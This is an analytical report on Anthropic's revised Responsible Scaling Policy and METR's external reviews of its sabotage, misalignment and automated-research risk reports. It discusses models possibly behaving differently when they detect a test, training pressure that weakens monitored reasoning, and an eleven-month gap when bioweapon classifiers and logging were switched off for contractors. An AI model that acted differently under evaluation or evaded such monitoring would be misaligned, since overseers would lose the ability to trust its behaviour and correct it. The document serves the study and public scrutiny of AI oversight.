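Karnofsky, speaking from inside the company, said that if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rules would have required a pause or slowdown. He said this could have badly damaged the company for little visible public benefit. He described enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds and that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call.

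He also argued that people work hardest towards goals that are ambitious but achievable. Staff across the company worked together on defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) because ASL-3 required them and they seemed possible. The next level seemed to require defences against state-backed attackers, which no one knew how to build in time, and the urgency disappeared.

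Outsiders can check some of these premises much better than others.

| Premise | What outsiders can check | What rests on the company's word or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can't settle how dangerous a model is | Published tests and trials | Whether unpublished results are equally unclear |
| Governments are acting slowly | Laws and bills | What Anthropic told officials in private |
| One company can't build the strongest defences | Published research on security | What the attempt would cost Anthropic |
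| A pause by one company would make the world less safe | Very little, unless a leading company pauses for a long time | How rivals would respond |
| The old rules discouraged honest assessment | Whether Anthropic reports crossed thresholds more readily now | What pressure staff felt |
| Achievable goals get more done | Whether Anthropic meets its Roadmap goals | Whether it would have done the work anyway |

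The security premise looks like the best documented of these, but the evidence doesn't quite fit the change. Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that its highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". However, Anthropic moved SL4, one level lower, to its industry-wide recommendations, and SL4 could be achievable even if SL5 isn't. Karnofsky did argue that defending against state-backed thieves would take so long that Anthropic would have to pause, potentially for years, or restrict its models about as severely. He may be right, but the reader then has to rely on an insider's estimate instead of RAND's report.

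The account of pressure on staff deserves some credence because it is embarrassing to Anthropic. It implies that the company's statements that its models were below the higher thresholds relied on judgements by people with a strong reason to reach that conclusion. But the account also supports a change that Karnofsky had been urging for about a year, so it isn't purely an admission against interest.

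If he is right, Anthropic should now be quicker to say that a model has crossed a threshold, since the penalty for saying so is smaller. This is harder to test because the same rewrite also raised the AI research threshold. A year without a declaration could mean that staff still feel pressure not to make one, or that no model has reached the higher threshold.

The argument about achievable goals has a different weakness, which is that neither earlier case shows how well such goals work without a threat behind them. The ASL-3 goals were achievable, but Anthropic had also committed not to release certain models until it met them. The next level's goals carried the same kind of threat but were not achievable. The Roadmap's goals are meant to be achievable and carry no such threat. Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to be enough pressure to meet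 them. Anthropic has already pushed back one Roadmap deadline by four and a half months, but one delay is little evidence either way.

### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Most of Karnofsky's critics didn't ask Anthropic to keep the old rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't. He objected that people had relied on the promise, that Anthropic had benefited from their reliance, and that breaking the promise would make the company's next one harder to trust.

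Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took a similar view. He thought the old RSP was so unworkable that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to drop it. But he also thought that people who break promises should be held accountable, even when breaking them is the best option left.

The main public evidence is an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. A critic complained that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage in which Anthropic committed to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and accused the critic of not having read it. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees also told him privately, more than a dozen times, that the RSP bound the company in advance.

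Hubinger has since defended the comment, saying he claimed only that the policy made its lines clear, not that Anthropic couldn't move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, also considers the comment a poor example, but he concedes that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this "merits criticism". He includes himself among those who acted poorly.

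The first version contained a commitment to pause, and Anthropic reserved the right to revise it, so both sides of the dispute can quote the document accurately. The texts can't show what employees told people in private. Thomas's concession is better evidence on that point because it comes from the side with a reason to deny it.

A commitment can affect what people do even if it is never triggered. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the RSP to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to binding rules. Thomas accepted that it had played some part in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation because he saw the early policy as an attempt to show that if-then rules worked, so that governments would write them into law.

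Announcing a change early is more honest than breaking a rule in secret. But both tell an outsider much the same about what a company will do, because a rule doesn't restrain a company that removes it before it becomes burdensome. Hubinger once thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

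Mowshowitz concluded that readers should treat everything in the new policy as a statement of intent. That seems right for promises that would be hard to keep, such as delaying a model to match a competitor's safeguards, but it is too harsh on promises that are easy to keep. A company that publishes a report every few months is quite likely to continue, and anyone can see if it stops.

### Why two reviewers came to like it better

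Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, at first had a rather negative opinion of version 3.0. They worried mainly that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the commitment to pause. They thought breaking that commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps drawn in regulators, but that Anthropic would not face the same reaction if it published a Risk Report describing the danger as unacceptably high and then justified going ahead.

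They became more positive after considering Anthropic's realistic options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even if it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures. They preferred this last option, and they valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports because no other company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

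Part of their reasoning is that they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The loss from the rewrite depends heavily on that estimate. It is ten times as large for someone who had given the company a 50% chance of keeping its word as for someone who had given it 5%. The lower figure gives less reason to worry about the change, but it also implies that the promise was worth little all along, including in the years when Anthropic's staff cited it as a reason for confidence.

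Williams and Freund still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is in effect "grading its own homework". They said it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. They also argued that if the real problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation than it had.

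They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without adding the reports. They thought the balance of good and harm would depend on how Anthropic carried out the update and how its competitors reacted. Their approval is therefore a forecast, which a text comparison made in March 2026 couldn't confirm.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next four and a half months. It described version 3.1, released on 2 April, as mostly clarification. That version added that Anthropic might pause even where its commitments about competitors didn't require it, and changed how the company would decide whether a model had crossed the AI research threshold.

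Version 3.2, of 29 April, clearly tightened the rules. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. The usefulness of this power depends on the trustees. Mowshowitz, writing before the change, saw little reason to have much confidence in the Trust, given who sat on it and how Anthropic had behaved.

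In version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. By July, the test was whether a model could replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. A company can't easily measure that, and outsiders can't measure it without testing the model themselves.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, tightened one disclosure rule and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in a public report, which it was already doing. It previously had to show the full text of each report to all staff with regular clearance. Now it has to show it to only 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasonably wants to protect very sensitive information as it grows, but the policy also relies on employees who have read the full text to object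 if the public version hides too much, and fewer people can now do that.

The same version lets Anthropic divide a report among several external reviewers. Each part must go to at least one reviewer, but it's possible that none of them will see the whole argument. They could then easily miss a flaw in how the parts fit together.

The AI research threshold changed in July for the second time since February. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress "dramatically" accelerates. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

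"Twice the rate" means two years' progress in one. If improvements in computing power and in methods each make training 3 times more effective a year, together they make it 9 times more effective. At twice that rate, training would become 9 × 9, or 81, times more effective in a year.

Suppose that without AI's help, progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and AI has kept it at 9. Since 9 is 3 × 3, AI has doubled the speed of research by fitting two years of progress into one. The threshold is still not crossed, because 9 is no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend would probably continue steadily, while the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That makes sense as a definition of a runaway, but it also means that AI could account for half of the progress without crossing the threshold.

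This definition also determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when Anthropic must commission an external review and when its promises about competitors apply. Anthropic both writes the definition and judges whether a model meets it.

Repeated redefinition is hard to interpret, because a conscientious company would keep correcting a threshold it found hard to define, as Anthropic says it did, but so would a company trying to avoid crossing it. Timing would be more informative. It would be a bad sign if Anthropic redefined a threshold shortly before finishing a model that would have crossed the old one. Outsiders know when the revisions were made, but they would need the company's test results to check for this.

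### The pause of November 2026

Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors' behaviour as an almost universal excuse to carry on, however risky that was. In his April essay, he said he would publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced something that might qualify, but news reports differed about what it was. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with a delay in training and listed paused launches among the company's voluntary safety practices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)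 mentions only a release in its headline, but the article also covers training.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Customers could still use its existing models. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could be longer if the work wasn't ready.

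Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But pretraining is only part of the work, and researchers can carry on with the rest while they wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tried to estimate the effect using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. The model suggests that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 6% of the delay, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

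A less prominent part of the announcement may matter more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, and both come from a group that wants AI development to slow down much more. Still, they are a reason to judge a pause by what it delays as well as by its length.

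The delay's cost to Anthropic is also unclear. Nolan reports that its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors had expected the delay to do serious commercial harm, the price would more likely have fallen. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, since investors were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay and to rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption.

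The staff transfers could be the greater sacrifice. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Outsiders can't yet tell how long those people will stay or what they will achieve.

By early December, the delay hadn't met Mowshowitz's condition. Six weeks isn't long by most standards, and nobody has shown that Anthropic lost much by waiting. The case that it had met the condition would be much stronger if Anthropic kept waiting well past January while a rival overtook it. The test would have been fairer if Mowshowitz had said in April how many months he had in mind and what loss would count. Because he didn't, he and Anthropic can both claim that the result supports them.

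The announcement is still some evidence against the harshest view of the rewrite, that Anthropic would never slow down unless a rule forced it to, because on Amodei's account it did so without one. But the company also had something to gain. Nolan notes that safety researchers had been breaking with it, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that it was not a safe AI lab. A short delay is a fairly easy way to respond to that criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote of the company's wider record that it sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

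### Scoring frameworks with a rubric

Comparing two versions of one company's policy shows the direction of change, but not how the policy compares with those of other companies. For that, assessors can write a rubric, score every framework on each of its criteria, and combine the scores into a total.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published them. Their 65 criteria were based on risk management in established safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved a great deal by adopting one another's practices. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a stated capability level at which the company would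 pause development.

These scores show that weak commitments to pause were a problem across the industry before Anthropic dropped its own. They predate version 3.0, so they can't show whether the rewrite improved the policy.

A rubric is a fixed list of criteria that the company didn't choose, so an assessor using one will notice what a new policy leaves out as well as what it adds. Assessors can also compare scores over time, provided they don't change the criteria.

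A policy's total score depends on how much weight each criterion gets, and for a change like Anthropic's the weights can determine whether the old or new policy scores higher. Suppose an assessor gives the old policy 60 out of 100 for binding limits and 20 for transparency, and gives the new one 30 and 60 (these scores are invented). With equal weights, the new policy scores 45 and the old one 40. If limits count twice as much as transparency, the old policy scores about 47 and the new one 40. The two tie when limits get about 57% of the weight. Two assessors could agree on every individual score and still disagree about whether the policy improved, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

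Rubrics also tend to reward promises regardless of how likely the company is to keep them. A firm commitment to pause earns full marks even if the assessor doubts, as Williams and Freund do, that the company would ever honour it. An assessor could correct for this by multiplying each score by the company's record of keeping similar promises, but no company has much of a record on promises that are expensive to keep.

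If scores begin to affect a company's reputation, the company can raise them by writing better documents. It might add a committee, a review schedule and a named officer, which are all easy to write down and easy for an assessor to find. Karnofsky has come to think that outsiders should compare companies' reports and Roadmaps instead of the wording of their policies. That comparison would be harder to game, although companies write the reports and Roadmaps too.

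The same problem affects checks on whether a company follows its policy. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to review whether it kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could truthfully confirm that every report came out on time and went to the right people, even if the safeguards in those reports didn't work.

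The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had detailed codes and signed annual self-assessments, so it would probably have scored well on a rubric. Yet King and Lenox found that its members improved their pollution performance more slowly than other companies did.

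## Outside experts' reviews of companies' risk reports

A company sets out what it promises to do about risks in its safety policy, and explains how large it thinks those risks are, and why, in its risk report. The report lets outsiders test the company's conclusion as well as compare its promises. In an external review, outside experts read the report, usually in a fuller version than the public gets, and judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion.

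Reviewers start from the company's argument and rely mostly on the company's data, though they can ask for more. They have to judge both whether the conclusion is true and whether the report justifies it. A company that reaches a true conclusion by a poor method will probably keep using that method after the conclusion stops being true. A reader who hears only that the reviewers agreed with the conclusion therefore misses their judgment of the reasoning behind it.

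METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for duties it might later take on under its RSP, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It examined nine routes to catastrophe and gave three general reasons to think them unlikely: the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, were poor at concealing what they did during such tasks, and probably had no stable harmful goals.

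For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's review of it, samples from its behavioural tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

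AI companies monitor the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but some kinds of training can make that reasoning a less reliable record of the model's thinking. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This could easily have been an honest mistake, but it favoured the company, and Anthropic found it only after an outside reviewer asked a follow-up question.

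METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, much as cheap-talk theory suggests questioning two informed sources separately. By publication it had interviewed only one employee, too few to catch much, and that person's account broadly matched the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training from one model to the next.

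METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. None of its objections was "critical", meaning likely to change the report's main conclusion. A draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident in its behavioural tests, since a model may act differently if it detects a test.

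The two organisations had a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also compared the public report with the full one and confirmed that the redactions were fairly small, marked in place, and made for good reasons. Without this check, readers would have had to wonder whether the redacted passages contained unfavourable findings.

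Some of METR's recommendations would make later reports easier to test. METR wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what could change the conclusion, and to make more predictions about how models would perform. A statement that no worrying incidents were found is weak evidence if nobody looked hard for them. METR also wanted Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and to share the records with reviewers.

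### Opus 4.6 and the help of hindsight

In March 2026, METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted version and other materials, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

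METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible to consider, but it means some of the support for METR's verdict came from outside Anthropic's report.

A few weeks without a visible incident are also fairly weak evidence. Suppose a seriously dangerous flaw would have a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in that time. Someone who initially thought such a flaw 5% likely should then lower that estimate only to about 3.6% if no incident occurs. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) The evidence arrives after the release, too late for the decision that the report is supposed to justify, and it never arrives for a model that only the company's own staff use.

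METR separately reviewed the report's first version, dated 11 February, and a revised version dated 3 March. It told readers to rely on its review of the first version. This is good practice because the first version shows what the company could do unaided, and a revision may partly reflect what the company learned about satisfying its reviewer.

### A true conclusion without adequate evidence

METR's third review, in May 2026, was much more critical. It examined the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under the company's rewritten policy. The danger is that a model could take over research in some field and speed it up so much that no one could manage the results. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

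METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes some of Anthropic's tests as "saturated", meaning that the model scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show what it couldn't do. Anthropic also cited a survey of 16 of its staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

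One problem was that the survey was small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said the model couldn't do a researcher's job, as many as 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

METR also objected that the survey questions were too coarse, and recommended more finely graded answers. If a survey asks only whether a model can replace a researcher, staff will answer "no" both for a model that speeds up their work by 10% and for one that nearly doubles their speed. METR found the same gap in Anthropic's wider argument, which left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

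The wording of a question also affects the answers. Staff tend to think about what the model does badly when asked "Could this model replace a colleague?" and about what it does well when asked "How long would last month's work have taken without it?" METR had also found in earlier research that people answering similar surveys tend to be badly calibrated, meaning that their estimates are less accurate than they think. Surveying more people wouldn't solve that problem if they all made the same mistake.

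Finally, Anthropic had miscounted one of the 16 answers to a question, treating a blank as a "no". The error matters in so small a survey, because a "yes" from that person would have made a unanimous result a divided one. A similar mistake occurred in Tesla's crash figures, where the regulator entered unknown mileage as zero. In both cases missing data was recorded as a convenient value, and finding the error required checking the data behind the summary.

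METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. It wrote that if it had to rely solely on the evidence in the original report, it would probably disagree with the conclusion. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one.

The evaluations deserve more weight than the lack of reports. A test can show directly that a model fails at a task, but a company that had automated a valuable kind of research would have good reasons not to report it.

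An outsider who read Anthropic's section without METR's review should therefore have changed their belief only slightly, since a survey like this could have produced similar results if the risk had been higher. Anthropic's staff may well have had better grounds for their conclusion than the report gives. But a risk report is meant to let other people check those grounds, and this section didn't.

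Anthropic revised the report in response. METR reviewed the new version and still did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. It recommended a larger survey with different framing, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress in AI.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's 186-page second Risk Report covered February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings. A company gains little by announcing that its products have become riskier, so the direction of the change is fairly believable. Its size is harder to interpret because neither label has a number attached.

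Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Broadly, they are that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that they are unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did. Anthropic also lists ways it might be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment, though this review is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. The structure helps critics because they can challenge each claim separately and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

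The report is less useful for comparing one period with another because Anthropic had redefined two of its thresholds since February. The report states this near the beginning, but readers still can't judge the models in the two reports against the same thresholds.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change their conclusions.

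Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its reasoning and internal contradictions. They are much less likely to find a blank survey answer counted as a "no", or a mistaken statement about how the company trained its models. METR found those problems in earlier reviews by using other material and asking follow-up questions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The fifth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November 2026 and again dealt with automated research. METR had much more information this time because the review was part of an eleven-week assessment inside the company. The reviewers could compare the public text with a private version and with a lot of internal data.

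In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's news article *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the point, reporting that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

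METR was right about the wording. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be quite precise for something this hard to measure, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic would have put the chance lower, because it thought its estimate was probably too high. Still, a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2.

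The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, but the July version of Anthropic's RSP makes the AI research threshold depend largely on whether progress has doubled in speed. Several of the company's other duties depend on that threshold. Anthropic set the threshold, measured itself against it, and told the public that it was below it.

The threshold also takes expected progress into account, so a speed-up slightly below twofold in July wasn't enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed it. The company also needed to state what further progress it expected.

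METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because a company sets an early-warning threshold so that models cross it before the danger is high. However, a warning is much less useful if the public hears about it nearly four months later.

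Readers know about the private wording because METR saw it and Anthropic let it become public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, so it deserves some credit for leaving in a sentence that made its own report look overconfident.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further than the reviewers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Cotra concluded from the published assessment and the text of the RSP that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

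These events give mixed support to Holden Karnofsky's argument that Anthropic would find it easier to admit crossing a threshold once its policy no longer threatened a pause. Within nine months of rewriting the policy, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold. But in August it told the public that the speed-up was below two, even though its own figures were inconclusive. METR's review came out five days before the declaration and may have hastened it, although Anthropic had already begun to change its wording.

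### How often the reasoning survived

The table leaves out the lightweight review of October 2026.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion about risk | Anthropic's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Accepted | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Accepted, with help from weeks of uneventful public use | Several weak supporting claims |
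| May 2026, automated research | Accepted because of later outside evidence | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| November 2026, automated research | Accepted | Public wording on speed-up too definite, and threshold plausibly crossed |

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk all four times, but had significant reservations about the supporting case each time. Outsiders should therefore trust Anthropic's overall ratings, at least up to July 2026, more than the arguments it published for them.

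The simplest explanation is that the conclusions were fairly easy to get right. In 2025, METR could tolerate weaknesses in the argument about sabotage partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. In May, it could point to tests that the model failed. A company can reason badly about a weak model and still be right that it is safe. This becomes less likely as models improve, and by August Anthropic itself rated the risk from misalignment higher than before.

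Four agreements also can't show how often METR would accept a false conclusion. In Gujarat, independent engineers remeasured the chimneys that auditors had tested and found how many illegal readings the auditors had passed. Nobody can remeasure a probability of catastrophe that way, but somebody could plant a serious error in a risk report and see how often reviewers find it. A few such trials would be better evidence of how reliable external review is than many more agreements.

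METR's criticisms are better evidence of its independence than its agreements. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence inadequate or pointed out a miscounted survey answer. But these criticisms harm the company much less than would a finding that its models were too dangerous to use, and METR hasn't yet had to decide whether to publish such a finding.

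None of the reviews compares Anthropic's current policy with the one it replaced. If METR confirms that the risk from a model is low, that doesn't show whether the risk would have been higher under the old policy. The reviews do support one part of Anthropic's case for rewriting the policy, that regular public reports would make its decisions easier to examine. Anthropic published a weak argument in February, and by May the public could read about its flaws.

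### Who controls the review

METR wrote all five reviews, so any blind spot it has could affect every one of them. Anthropic has begun to bring in other evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says the company is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR has less financial reason to be lenient than the auditors in Gujarat, who lived on fees from the plants they inspected. METR (2026) evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free tokens to run them, and METR needs both for its research. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company doesn't pay it.

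The company's control over publication varies from one agreement to another. For the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the October 2026 review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The terms were better by November, when Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

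Letting companies veto the publication of reviews can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose that reviewers criticise 60% of flawed reports and approve the other 40%, and that companies veto half of the critical reviews. Then 57% of the published reviews of flawed reports will be favourable. Readers can't correct for this unless they know both how many reviews evaluators started and how many were published.

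Redaction remains a problem even under better terms. In METR's wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers could see that something was missing, but they still had to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

Reviewers can also miss a problem because it falls outside the section they are reading. METR's five reviews covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not biological weapons, an area where Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the August report left cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the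 report, and said that if he were the Trust, he would request one next time.

### Replies to the criticism

Anthropic defends its redactions by saying that some information about its safety work would help malicious users or competitors. It presents outside evaluators as the solution, because they can study the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its RSP, responded on X to the November assessment. According to Brinsa, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

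This reason is plausible, but it would apply to careful and careless companies alike, and outsiders can't evaluate it without seeing the details. In 2025, METR read the redacted passages and said publicly that it agreed with Anthropic's decisions about them. Such an endorsement is more useful to readers than the company's own explanation, and evaluators could give or withhold one in every review.

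Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for opening itself to investigation, though he had been very critical of its rewritten RSP. He would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them if the assessment couldn't have happened otherwise. He also liked that the August report estimated both absolute and marginal risk. He was less happy with how Anthropic handled objections. In several places, he thought, the company essentially conceded a version of his criticism and then reached the same conclusion as if it hadn't. Safety engineers know this fault from "apologetic" safety cases.

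A more basic objection is that reviewers don't yet have much to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but METR had to decide for itself what counted as adequate evidence, and another competent reviewer might have set a different standard.

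If that is right, expert verdicts can't replace publishing the evidence, because other researchers need it to work out what the standards should be. Anyone who can see the survey can check the finding in METR's May review that a blank answer became a "no". But METR's agreement that the risk was very low depended much more on judgement, and Anthropic's critics have to decide how far to trust it.

Mowshowitz wants someone to see the full evidence without needing Anthropic's permission. He suggests that Congress ask for the unredacted November assessment, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

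## Assessment and audit from inside the company

In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude models and rate their answers. The company disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report.

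Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models with the bioweapon filters off, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic left the vetting to outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for.

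The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a list of suspicious conversations to review. The Next Web does not report how Anthropic first noticed, which matters because a company that finds a gap through routine checks is more likely to find the next one than a company that finds it by luck. In April 2026 an outside tip exposed a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a credential that gave them unauthorised access to several models. One of these was Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks.

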